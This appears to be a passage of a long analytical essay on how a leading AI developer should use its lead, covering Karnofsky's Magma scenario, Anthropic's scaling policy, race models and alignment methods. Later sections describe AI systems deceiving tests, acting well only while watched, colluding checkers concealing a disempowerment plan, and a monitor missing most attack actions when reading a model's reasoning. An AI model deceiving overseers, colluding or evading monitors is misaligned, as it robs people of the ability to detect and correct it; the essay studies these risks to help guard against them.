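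He gives no figure for how confident a developer should be, and treats the difficulty as part of the problem. One way to set a stricter standard would be to require inaction risk to exceed action risk by some multiple, such as three, to allow for bias. But in the original example, if Magma is right about everything but waits an extra half-year to be sure, it adds more than eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A stricter standard is worthwhile if developers are mostly overconfident, which seems likely, but it shouldn't be so strict that no evidence could meet it.

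### Deploying the most aligned system, whoever built it

So far Magma has had to choose between deploying its own system and waiting. The two researchers who extended Karnofsky's alignment analysis suggested that the leading developers could instead agree to deploy whichever of their systems turns out to be most aligned. They thought this would probably be better than Karnofsky's plan if developers could manage it, and doubted that he would disagree.

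The argument starts with the idea that alignment comes in degrees. One system might be honest only when its user wants it to be, another almost always honest, and a third honest in a way that people can verify. Luck also affects how aligned a system is, because a developer has to bet on some safety methods over others without knowing which will work. The company that tries hardest therefore won't always build the most aligned system.

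In the first illustration, the leader has a 10% chance of producing a system whose values people could safely trust with the future, and a rival has a 4% chance. If the leader then tests its system, a disappointing result could easily push its estimate below 4%. For example, testing might lower the estimate to 2% in six cases out of ten and raise it to 22% in the other four, which still averages 10%. In those six cases, the leader would prefer to give the rival a chance, even though it started with the better odds.

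They also built a small mathematical model. Each company's alignment is a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of its safety effort. The leader's effort is 1 and the rival's is 0.75, so the leader's system lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the rival's between 0.25 and 1.25. The value of the future is the square of the alignment of whichever system shapes it. The expected value of using the rival's system is therefore

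∫ *x*² d*x* from 0.25 to 1.25 ≈ 0.646.

The same calculation for the leader gives about 1.083, so without a test the leader should use its own system. The test halves the leader's uncertainty about its system's alignment. If the result is *n*, the leader thinks the alignment lies within 0.25 of *n*, and the expected value is *n*² + 1/48. This equals the rival's 0.646 when *n* is about 0.791. The researchers print 0.798, which doesn't follow from their equation but makes little difference. They assume that *n* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so there is about a 30% chance that it falls below this point and the leader should prefer the rival's system.

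The 30% depends heavily on how the test works. In the model, a result of 0.5 would make the leader think that the system's alignment could be as low as 0.25, which it had previously ruled out. A more consistent test might show whether the system is in the upper or lower half of its original range. This also halves the uncertainty, but the leader should then prefer the rival's system half the time.

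The model also makes switching look more valuable than it is. With the simpler test, being able to use the rival's untested system raises expected value by only about 3%. If both companies test their systems this way and use the better one, the gain is about 10%, and the rival's system is the better one a quarter of the time. Most of the benefit therefore comes from testing both systems.

The practical obstacles are larger than the mathematical ones. If a misaligned system can fool the tests, the companies may choose the system that deceives best. The researchers expected restraint to be difficult because the company whose system is chosen gets the prestige, so they suggested finding ways to honour developers that hold back. Under Karnofsky's idea of having AI companies own shares in one another, a company that held back would still profit, though any such deal would have to satisfy competition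 law. An agreement between careful companies also wouldn't restrain a careless company that hadn't signed it.

### Anthropic's version of the decision

Anthropic has since had to weigh similar risks in public. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a revision Karnofsky had advocated, took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It dropped that commitment because a developer that stopped alone would let the least careful developers set the pace, and would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

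An appendix describes how its promises depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research helps to double the pace of AI progress. In version 3.4, in force from July 2026, the promises are these:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed, unless it comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead.
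- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

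The first promise applies to situations like the first year of the worked example, when Magma can wait with no downside. The second applies when every developer near the front is careful. Neither covers the case that makes the deployment problem hard, in which a close rival is careless, or nobody can tell whether it is.

In that situation Anthropic may justify going ahead partly with a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies on this argument, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safety measures, and describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight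 body, must both approve the decision.

Under Karnofsky's original rule, a small marginal risk does not by itself justify deployment. In the worked example with no working defence, Magma's system adds only about two percentage points to a rival danger of 10%, but deploying is still worse than waiting because the system removes none of that danger. The required discussion of benefits could show this, but only if Anthropic explains how its system would reduce the danger from others. General benefits, such as being able to do safety research, are harder to compare with a risk of catastrophe.

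The burden of proof has also shifted. Under Karnofsky's high bar, a developer should hold back when it is unsure. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Greater uncertainty about rivals thus leaves it with fewer obligations. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it would use its own judgement to decide.

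Karnofsky defended the change on the day Anthropic announced it. He said a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which he had helped to develop in 2023. He mainly wanted to give companies a strong incentive to work on safety and to try out measures that governments could later require. He thought the old policy had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching its next capability thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching protections ready by then unless the company paused, potentially for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals.

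He also thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would fail as a warning. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make the company look deluded, encourage other developers, and help them raise money and recruit. He compared the leader in a race to the player best placed to offer a draw, since a losing side's offer gets little notice. He thought a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he had very little confidence that he could specify them in advance, so he didn't want Anthropic to commit to one. He saw the promises about competitors as a way to signal intentions and thought their benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small.

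### The case against the new policy

Some critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said that the old policy bound the company like the ropes that kept Odysseus from steering towards the Sirens. Others said that people had made career decisions on this basis. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that his own earlier writing had suggested escape clauses in case a less careful developer was about to pull ahead. This defends his own consistency well, but it defends the company less well, given how Anthropic itself describes the earlier commitment.

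A more important criticism, made by one commenter, is that "cautious" and "incautious" describe what developers do rather than permanent qualities of certain companies. If a cautious company moves as fast as it can to keep up with a reckless one, it is no longer clear why anyone should call it cautious. The objection also applies to the minefield picture, because Karnofsky's hope that cautious developers will stay ahead assumes that they can do so and remain cautious.

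Every developer can reason this way. Two companies might each put the risk from their own system at 10% and the risk from the other's at 40%, and each would conclude that it should deploy first to protect the world from the other. Their estimates can't both be right, and if both systems carry a 40% risk, each company would be deploying a very dangerous system because it believed that doing so was safer.

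Karnofsky could fairly answer that one company's restraint doesn't help if the others ignore it, but the main dispute is whether they would. In 2022 he described two companies that would both love to go slowly but race because each fears the other, and he hoped they could reach a deal. He no longer thinks this describes the real industry, but he chose not to name the companies that would welcome a competitor's pause, so outsiders can't easily check. If he is right, the new policy avoids a useless sacrifice, but if the rivals would have slowed down too, the company loses one of the few ways to find that out.

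Some critics also thought Amodei was treating public opinion as something companies can only accept. They argued that a leading developer could build political support for a pause by saying clearly that one was possible and desirable. In November 2026, Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argued that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. But he did call for laws to slow development.

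Another criticism was that at least one company should remain committed to showing that its systems are safe. If none does, releasing a powerful model without such evidence may become normal. This seems right even if Karnofsky's view of the other companies is correct, because regulators tend to look at what the industry already does. Karnofsky himself had observed that governments are much easier to persuade to require something that AI developers already do.

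### A voluntary delay

In November 2026 Anthropic chose to hold back. It delayed the start of the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It said it might extend the training delay if its progress on safety and security was not good enough by January (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

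Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the view that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible. In February, Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, so it doesn't contradict Karnofsky, but it does suggest that a company can be willing to wait without a binding promise. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. Nolan reported that its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the longer-term cost.

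Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is a short time for safety work, and at the rate assumed in the worked example, it would reduce a 10% risk of catastrophe to about 8.5%. How the company uses the time matters more. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

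Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to Lotz. The delay comes before the first point at which a misaligned system could interfere with its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more powerful model helps build the next one. A legal requirement would also bind competitors, so a company would give up less of its lead by waiting.

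## How long must the lead be, and can it be lengthened?

Magma's assumed lead of 6 to 24 months is how long it can wait before a competitor could deploy a similar but less safe system. This is not quite the same as how far ahead its technology is.

Part of the lead may come from money, better algorithms or more talented staff, and the rest from rivals' caution. Suppose one rival is two months behind but would spend four months on safety before deploying, and a careless rival is seven months behind. Magma can then wait six months, although its technical lead is only two. If the careful rival lost interest in safety, Magma's lead would fall to two months even if no one had made technical progress.

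The range covers only Magma's first transformative system. Once Magma has a system it trusts, Karnofsky wants it to build better ones and stay ahead, so the race could last much longer than two years. Magma then has to regain the lead time it uses. If it starts nine months ahead and uses three months of that lead on each new system without regaining any, it has no lead left after three systems.

How long a lead Magma needs depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk, which nobody knows. In the earlier worked example, every six months of work halved the risk, so cutting a 10% risk of catastrophe to 1% would take about 20 months. If each halving took a year, a 24-month lead would still leave a risk of 2.5%.

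### Is the middle of the range realistic?

An extension of Karnofsky's alignment analysis suggests that real leads would fall outside this range, being longer if the leading laboratories cooperated and shorter if they competed and spied on one another.

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), illustrates how competition and spying can shorten a lead. In mid-2026 the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, the American leader. By August 2027 DeepCent has a stolen OpenBrain model and is only two months behind. Leads can also shrink without theft. One reader of the scenario pointed out that companies publish results, that their employees talk at parties, and that OpenAI had once been the clear front-runner and no longer was.

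The argument is weaker if developers cooperate only partly. American companies might slow down together, by agreement or because a law requires it, while Chinese companies carry on. The Americans could then wait roughly as long as China needed to catch up, which might well be six months to two years. So the middle of the range is possible, but Magma would probably need help from its closest competitors to reach it.

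### Real leads in late 2026

The top companies are very close, judging by their public models. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March, when the best models scored below 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3%, according to two reviews by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Scores had risen by about ten points a month on average, so the gap between the two models equals roughly one month of progress. It is also uncertain which model is ahead, because OpenAI's scored 100% on a set-up adapted for it.

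Models with downloadable weights are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. The gap also depends on the skill. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. None of these figures measures the gap in AI research ability, which Magma would most want to know because it determines how soon a rival could start the same self-accelerating loop.

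They also leave out unreleased models. If *d* is the time a developer takes to release a model after finishing it, then

true gap = public gap + *d* (leader) − *d* (follower).

Suppose an open-weight developer appears to be three months behind, judging by release dates, and releases its models a month after finishing them. If the leader keeps its models private for four months after finishing them, the true gap is six months. The apparent gap can also overstate the lead, when a follower is holding back a better model than any it has released. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models may soon make its rivals appear to catch up even if Anthropic is still ahead.

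Private evidence helps only a little in estimating a lead. METR's November assessment of Anthropic estimated how fast the company was moving, but gave much less information about how far ahead it was. Magma would know about its own unreleased models but would have to guess about everyone else's. It could easily slow down because it wrongly believed it was ahead, or rush because it feared a rival that was far behind.

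### What a month is worth

At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the earlier pace. As research speeds up, the same lead in months therefore means a larger difference in ability.

The numbers in *AI 2027* show how far this could go. Its authors describe each company's speed with a "progress multiplier", which compares its progress on algorithms with what it would achieve without AI help. In August 2027 OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25 and DeepCent one of 10. Each month, OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary progress and DeepCent makes 10, so the difference between them grows by 15 months. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 50 in September, when a two-month gap could cover about eight years of ordinary progress. (The authors expect diminishing returns to set in, and algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in normal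 times, so the real difference would be smaller.)

How long the leader can wait depends on the follower's speed, so acceleration gives the leader extra time only if it doesn't spread to the follower. If OpenBrain got one month ahead at a multiplier of 25 and then stopped, DeepCent would need two and a half months to catch up at a multiplier of 10, but only one month if it also reached 25.

AI could speed up safety research too. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025). If AI made this research ten times faster for eight months, it would produce more than six years of ordinary progress in that time. A month of delay is therefore most useful when AI systems are good enough to do useful safety work but not yet too dangerous to use for it.

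### Clymer's plan for a company that may be behind

Clymer also calls his imagined company Magma, but it is in a weaker position than Karnofsky's. At the start of 2025 it is within a few months of the frontier and may not be in the lead. It expects AI to be able to automate AI research within three years, and its only aim is to prevent a takeover by AI or by a small group of people.

Until AI makes AI software research about three times faster, this Magma should develop more capable models at nearly full speed. It should put some money and staff into preparing for later risks, but not enough to slow it by more than about 5%. Clymer admits that this sounds reckless, but argues that models won't yet be very dangerous, that other companies probably wouldn't slow down in response, and that better models will give Magma more influence and more help with safety. After that point, the risks grow,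 restraint is more likely to persuade others to slow down too, and Magma may do better to slow down.

Clymer then sees three options. The best is a pause agreed by the leading developers and lasting more than about four months. If that looks unlikely and Magma is still among the leaders, it should keep developing AI until it can hand its research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its staff. If it is about to fall permanently behind, it should stop improving its models and use its computers and staff for safety research and public warnings. Clymer calls this option self-destruction. A company six months behind might have only a few months of influence left, because the leader could soon have AI that improves itself without human help.

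One reader of the plan estimated that if the leading company shut down and explained that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, there was about a 15% chance that the other important developers would listen. The reader expected them to ignore a company that wasn't in the lead. If that is right, a warning is most effective when it comes from the leading company, which also gives up the most by issuing it.

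The plan depends on Magma noticing when to change course, and Anthropic may already be past that point. Clymer thought tripling the speed of software research might speed up overall AI progress by about 1.5 times. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI help alone had made progress about 1.8 times faster. Those figures are very uncertain, and the two speedups are measured from slightly different dates. But a company following this plan could no longer justify continuing at full speed just by saying that the dangerous period hasn't started.

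### Two months in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* has two endings, which split in October 2027. By then OpenBrain suspects that its latest system, Agent-4, is working against it. DeepCent is two months behind. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of company executives and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, five times the expertise it had before. They catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies and shut it down. OpenBrain then trains a replacement, Safer-1, which speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it has to reason in English that people can read, so it can't plot much without the researchers noticing.

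The lead is gone by December. OpenBrain regains it because the US president has used emergency powers to shut down the projects of the five companies trailing it and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028 and is slowly pulling ahead again by February.

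In this story, a two-month lead is enough to detect a dangerous model and replace it with one that people can monitor. Aligning a model takes longer than two months and depends on the extra computing power. The authors wrote the ending as a plausible way for humans to stay in control, but they don't recommend it as a plan. The ending also depends on a good deal of luck, since the new training methods work within weeks. One of the authors later said the real race looked closer than he had thought, although he still found it reasonable to expect one company to be a couple of months ahead in a few years.

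### Greenblatt's four levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, sorts plans by how much people are willing to do about misalignment. The time available ranges from about a decade under a strong international agreement to almost nothing at a company that won't slow down. The table compares his plans with the others.

| Plan | Time available | What the time buys |
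|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's Magma | 6–24 months before a less careful rival could deploy | Extra alignment work and testing before deployment |
| Clymer's Magma | No assured lead; within a few months of the frontier | Over six years of ordinary safety progress, if AI makes research 10 times faster for 8 months |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2 months, later regained with other companies' computing power | Time to catch a misaligned model and build one people can monitor |
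| Greenblatt's Plan A | About 10 years, through an international agreement | A slow transition with heavy investment in safety and security |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1–3 years, with strong help from the US government | Sustained work on misalignment while the government protects the lead |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2–9 months, from the leading company alone | Safety work for as much of the lead as the company will spend |
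| Greenblatt's Plan D | Little or none that the company will use | Work by 10–30 concerned employees with about 3% of its computing power |

Karnofsky's range overlaps with both Plan B and Plan C. One determined company might manage a lead at the lower end on its own, but a lead of a year or more would probably need a government's help. A lead does not improve safety if the company won't use it, as Plan D illustrates.

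### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to model how much safety a competing developer would choose. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins.

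A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe win by someone else at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will therefore stay behind as long as

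(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the safest level that keeps it in front, which is Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

Magma therefore needs a lead equal to the time that full safety takes multiplied by *e*. If full safety takes 12 months and Magma is six months ahead, it can do only half the safety work when *e* is 1, leaving a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity to 0.5 would let Magma do all the work, as would doubling its lead to 12 months.

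More teams make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together in capability. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also makes it more dangerous. Suppose that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that *e* is 1. If two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everything, the leader's safety level equals the gap between them, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%. With five teams, the chance is 80% if they know nothing and 83% if they know everything.

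This is a reason to be cautious about schemes that only reveal who is ahead. A company that learns a rival is just behind may cut its safety work to stay in front. But the teams in the model can't negotiate, and real companies may need some of the same information to reach an agreement and check that others are keeping it.

### Deals between rivals

In Karnofsky's example of an avoidable race, two companies would both rather go slowly but hurry because each fears the other. If their fears are mistaken, they are taking risks that neither wants.

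They could agree to share safety research, slow down together or even merge. They could also hold shares in one another, which reduces enmity (*e* in the model) because a company with a large stake in Magma loses less when Magma wins. A reader of his analysis doubted that much enmity was justified. The reader thought that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI knew what it would do with great power in the long run, much less that it would use it better than the other.

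Karnofsky expected deals to become easier once Magma was clearly likely to win the race. Before that, companies disagree too much about their chances. Suppose four companies each think they have a 40% chance of winning, and each wants at least 40% of the combined business to drop out. Together they want 160%, so no division will satisfy them all. If everyone can see that Magma is far ahead, the others will settle for less.

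Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products and lets regulators block mergers between large competitors. An agreement to delay a dangerous system may be good for the public but can look to outsiders like an agreement to protect profits. Karnofsky noted that companies would have to design any agreement carefully to avoid breaking such rules.

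AI companies have found ways to combine without formal mergers. The National Association of Attorneys General describes arrangements in which a large company hires a start-up's key people and licenses its technology instead of buying it. In a related deal, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder to lead Meta's AI work. These arrangements raise unsettled questions in competition law. Magma could use them to gain talent and extend its technical lead, but hiring a start-up's founders does nothing to slow a rival of Magma's own size.

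### Do the rivals want to slow down?

All of this assumes that rivals would like to slow down if they could do so safely. By the time of his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky no longer believed this. To show how little depended on people like him, he imagined that everyone who shared his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies. He thought progress would slow a little, because some talented people would be gone, but the remaining companies would take over most of the investment and carry on.

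In the model, a rival that doesn't believe in the danger will put no effort into safety, whatever Magma does. Magma can then put only as much effort into safety as its lead allows, just as if the rival hated it. Reassuring such a rival about Magma's intentions won't help, because it isn't racing out of fear of Magma.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the race was more of a coordination problem around 2019 to 2021, when a few companies with worried leaders were in front. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a withdrawal by safety-minded people would have slowed progress more in the past, though still only moderately, but that the delay would have been worth less because people weren't doing much with the extra time. His point about the lower value of early delay fits Clymer's view that it makes sense to save most of a delay for later.

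Wiblin also raised the possibility that company leaders were privately more worried than they admitted. Karnofsky said he would be embarrassed if this turned out to be true, and very surprised if it were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China. Axios reported that in September 2026 Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. That counts somewhat against Karnofsky's view, but supporting a slowdown in public is easy, and none of them had to stop anything. A company that is unwilling to slow down alone may also be quite willing to accept a rule that binds everyone. Karnofsky's argument is much stronger against hoping that others will follow one company's example than against such a rule.

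### Three proposals to slow everyone down

The 2026 proposals all try to give developers more time without asking one company to give up its position. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This effort wouldn't give Magma more time at first. But if the tools let each developer check what the others were doing, Magma and a rival could believe each other's promises to wait.

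Amodei's plan would give Magma time directly, through the compulsory wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. At the rate in the worked example, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut a 10% risk to about 8% or 7%. The wait could reduce the risk further if AI were speeding up the safety work. At ten times the usual speed, 90 days would be worth almost two and a half years of research.

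The law would not bind competitors in other countries, so two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead over them. One wait is about as long as the gap Raschka measured between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public closed ones. Amodei's plan therefore works best if American developers are further ahead of China than their public models suggest, or if China adopts a similar rule. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, so that no new version counts as a much stronger model.

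The plan also faces political opposition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Rules that are expensive to follow would probably hurt smaller rivals most. Supporting them could be another way for Magma to lengthen its lead, so a sceptic would distrust Magma for doing so.

Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit at the end of November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that laboratories would agree on a series of caps on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Magma would stop at the cap while its rivals caught up, but this would do little harm if they could not pass it either. The wait would last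 as long as the safety work took, instead of a fixed number of days. Developers would then race to show that their systems were safe, which is an improvement only if the tests can distinguish a safe system from one that has learned to pass them.

The caps also need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could stay under the cap while making its models more capable in ways that perplexity doesn't detect. Kaplan expected companies to use more reinforcement learning in response, which Cotra argues teaches a model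 to please its judges.

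## What should the leader do before it trusts its own system?

In Phase 1, Magma is close to building transformative AI but has no system that is both that powerful and reliably aligned. Karnofsky says Magma should use its lead in this period mainly to align its system, prevent theft, seek deals with rivals, and produce evidence and safety methods that other developers can use. Meanwhile, IAIA, the imagined monitoring body, would press other developers to behave like Magma.

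Ideally the system would pursue what people would want if they fully understood what it was doing. Nobody knows how to reward that, because people don't know what they would want with that understanding. Karnofsky therefore adds some more modest aims. An honest system gives non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions, a corrigible one lets people change it or shut it down, and a legible one helps people follow its reasoning. For example, if Magma asked for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as today's best, a legible system would teach the engineers enough to design the panel themselves, while an illegible one might send factories pages of baffling instructions that work.

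Honesty alone would prevent many disasters, since Magma could ask whether a plan would leave people safe, informed and free from manipulation. But Magma can only reward answers that look honest to its best judges, and the same limit applies to the other properties it wants. Each property may also make the system less capable. The two researchers who extended Karnofsky's alignment analysis thought that making a system 100 times less capable to make it twice as legible might not be worth it, because Magma needs the system to do useful work. They added that laboratories underinvest in safety so heavily that this tradeoff rarely matters in practice.

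### Safe enough to sell, but not to trust

Magma wants many copies of its system to do research on their successors, repair Magma's security and advise it about rivals, when people can check only a little of the work. This is riskier than selling a product that occasionally goes wrong. Carmakers crash test cars, try them on quiet roads and recall them if a fault appears later. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* presents this as how we would like AI safety to work, but Magma may be unable to recall its copies if they turn out to be misaligned.

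The King Lear problem matters so much in Phase 1 because a system with almost any ambitious goal would have a reason to behave well while Magma can still retrain it or switch it off, and a reason to stop behaving well once it could take control.

Volkswagen programmed its engines to limit emissions only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. An AI system might likewise behave well only when it is being tested. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen by testing cars on real roads and working out how the cheating device operated. Magma, the leading developer, has no equivalent of either method, because it can't safely give a system a real chance to seize power and can't read the system's goals in its weights.

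A good commercial record doesn't solve this problem. After a million conversations without a serious failure, a statistician might put a model's failure rate below about three in a million, but only for conversations of the same kind. The model would not have had a realistic way to escape human control in any of them.

### Rewarding the right behaviour

Accurate reinforcement is meant to fix the central problem in Cotra's argument, which is that judges make mistakes and so reward a model for fooling them. Magma could break a hard task into pieces small enough for people to assess, use AI to teach its judges what the model knows, or spend far more time on each judgement. It could also reward the model based on what its internal state appears to show, not only on what it writes.

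All of these can fail. A program may do harm as a whole even if each piece looks harmless. If Magma rewards internal states that look honest, it may teach the model to disguise dishonest ones. The extension suggests using two quite different tools to read the model's internal states and keeping one out of training, so that a model that has learned to satisfy the training tool is less likely to fool the other. Even perfect rewards would shape behaviour only in the situations that come up in training, and nobody knows how a model will extend what it has learned to a situation where it has real power.

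Adversarial training is meant to narrow that gap. Magma's researchers would look for inputs that lead the model to do something it should never do, such as exploit a security hole or resist shutdown, and penalise it whenever it does so. They could search systematically by making small changes to an input and measuring whether the bad behaviour becomes more likely. Karnofsky hopes that a model trained this way would treat any apparent chance to seize power as another test set by the researchers.

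He also warns that this could fail because a sufficiently capable model might work out that the earlier temptations were all tests and that the current one is real. Magma would be better off if it could simulate situations that it can't create. His example in 2022 was testing how a language model would continue a text that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had then. With a very good method of this kind, he would fear a late betrayal only from vastly superintelligent systems, but he didn't know whether anyone could develop such a method.

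### Weaker systems

Magma might get some of the help it needs from systems too limited to be very dangerous. It could build one that solves narrow problems without understanding its own situation, or one that pursues only immediate results and so has little reason to deceive people now for a later gain. It could also reward a system for plans that people approve of, regardless of how well the plans later work. Such a system gains nothing by secretly tampering with the outside world to improve its results.

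The system may still gain by writing plans that look better than they are. One of the two researchers doubted that persuading a supervisor to approve a bad plan is much harder than manipulating events, particularly when the task is beyond the supervisor's ability. He also expected the approach to make advanced systems much less capable, because a lot of skilled thinking is intuitive and doesn't divide into steps that people can check. He thought no team of a million chess players rated 1500 could beat one player rated 2800. That is a good reason to doubt that limited systems could do Magma's hardest research. Karnofsky didn't think this very likely either, but such systems may be more useful as guards.

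### AI systems that check other AI systems

Karnofsky puts much of his hope in what he calls AI checks and balances, where some AI systems would look for lies, security holes and dangerous plans in the work of others. Supervision could then improve as the supervised systems become more capable. A checking system might also notice opportunities for deception that people would miss, because it thinks similarly to the system it checks.

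That similarity also makes collusion easier. Suppose one system proposes a plan that would disempower humanity, and Magma asks a second system to criticise the plan. The second system might see the danger but keep quiet because it expects whichever AI systems take control to reward it later. The two systems wouldn't need to exchange messages to collude if they already had the same goals.

Magma can make collusion harder by using checkers that differ in size, training, goals and access to information. The extension also suggests limiting how they can communicate, shutting them down after each exchange and making them compete. Suppose Magma divides a fixed reward among the checkers according to how many flaws each one finds. If they agree to report none, a checker that breaks the agreement by reporting a single flaw gets the whole reward. This works only if the checkers care more about the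 reward than about what the agreement promises them.

If one AI system accuses another of lying, either could be the liar, and until Magma has a system it trusts, a person must make the final judgment. The two researchers were more pessimistic than Karnofsky about relying on human judges. The original theoretical case for debate between AI systems assumed a judge who reasons perfectly, and arguments between people don't reliably end in the truth. Juries often reach the right verdict, but perhaps only because human witnesses and lawyers distort the facts less than a determined AI would. In one experiment, AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries, but as far as the researchers could tell, it hadn't shown that the criticisms helped people distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

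More recent evidence gives some support to their doubts, although it concerns AI judges rather than people. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how one of its monitoring systems would have handled an attack by its model Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the target as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. This suggests that giving a judge more explanation can make its verdict worse, though it wasn't a test of debate, in which an opponent could have challenged the claim that the target was simulated.

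Karnofsky has a partial answer. If Magma is overwhelmed by AI arguments that nobody can settle, it has at least learned that misalignment is a serious problem. Magma can also act on a warning from a checker that rarely raises false alarms, even if it can't follow the whole argument.

### Does a small chance of getting caught deter deception?

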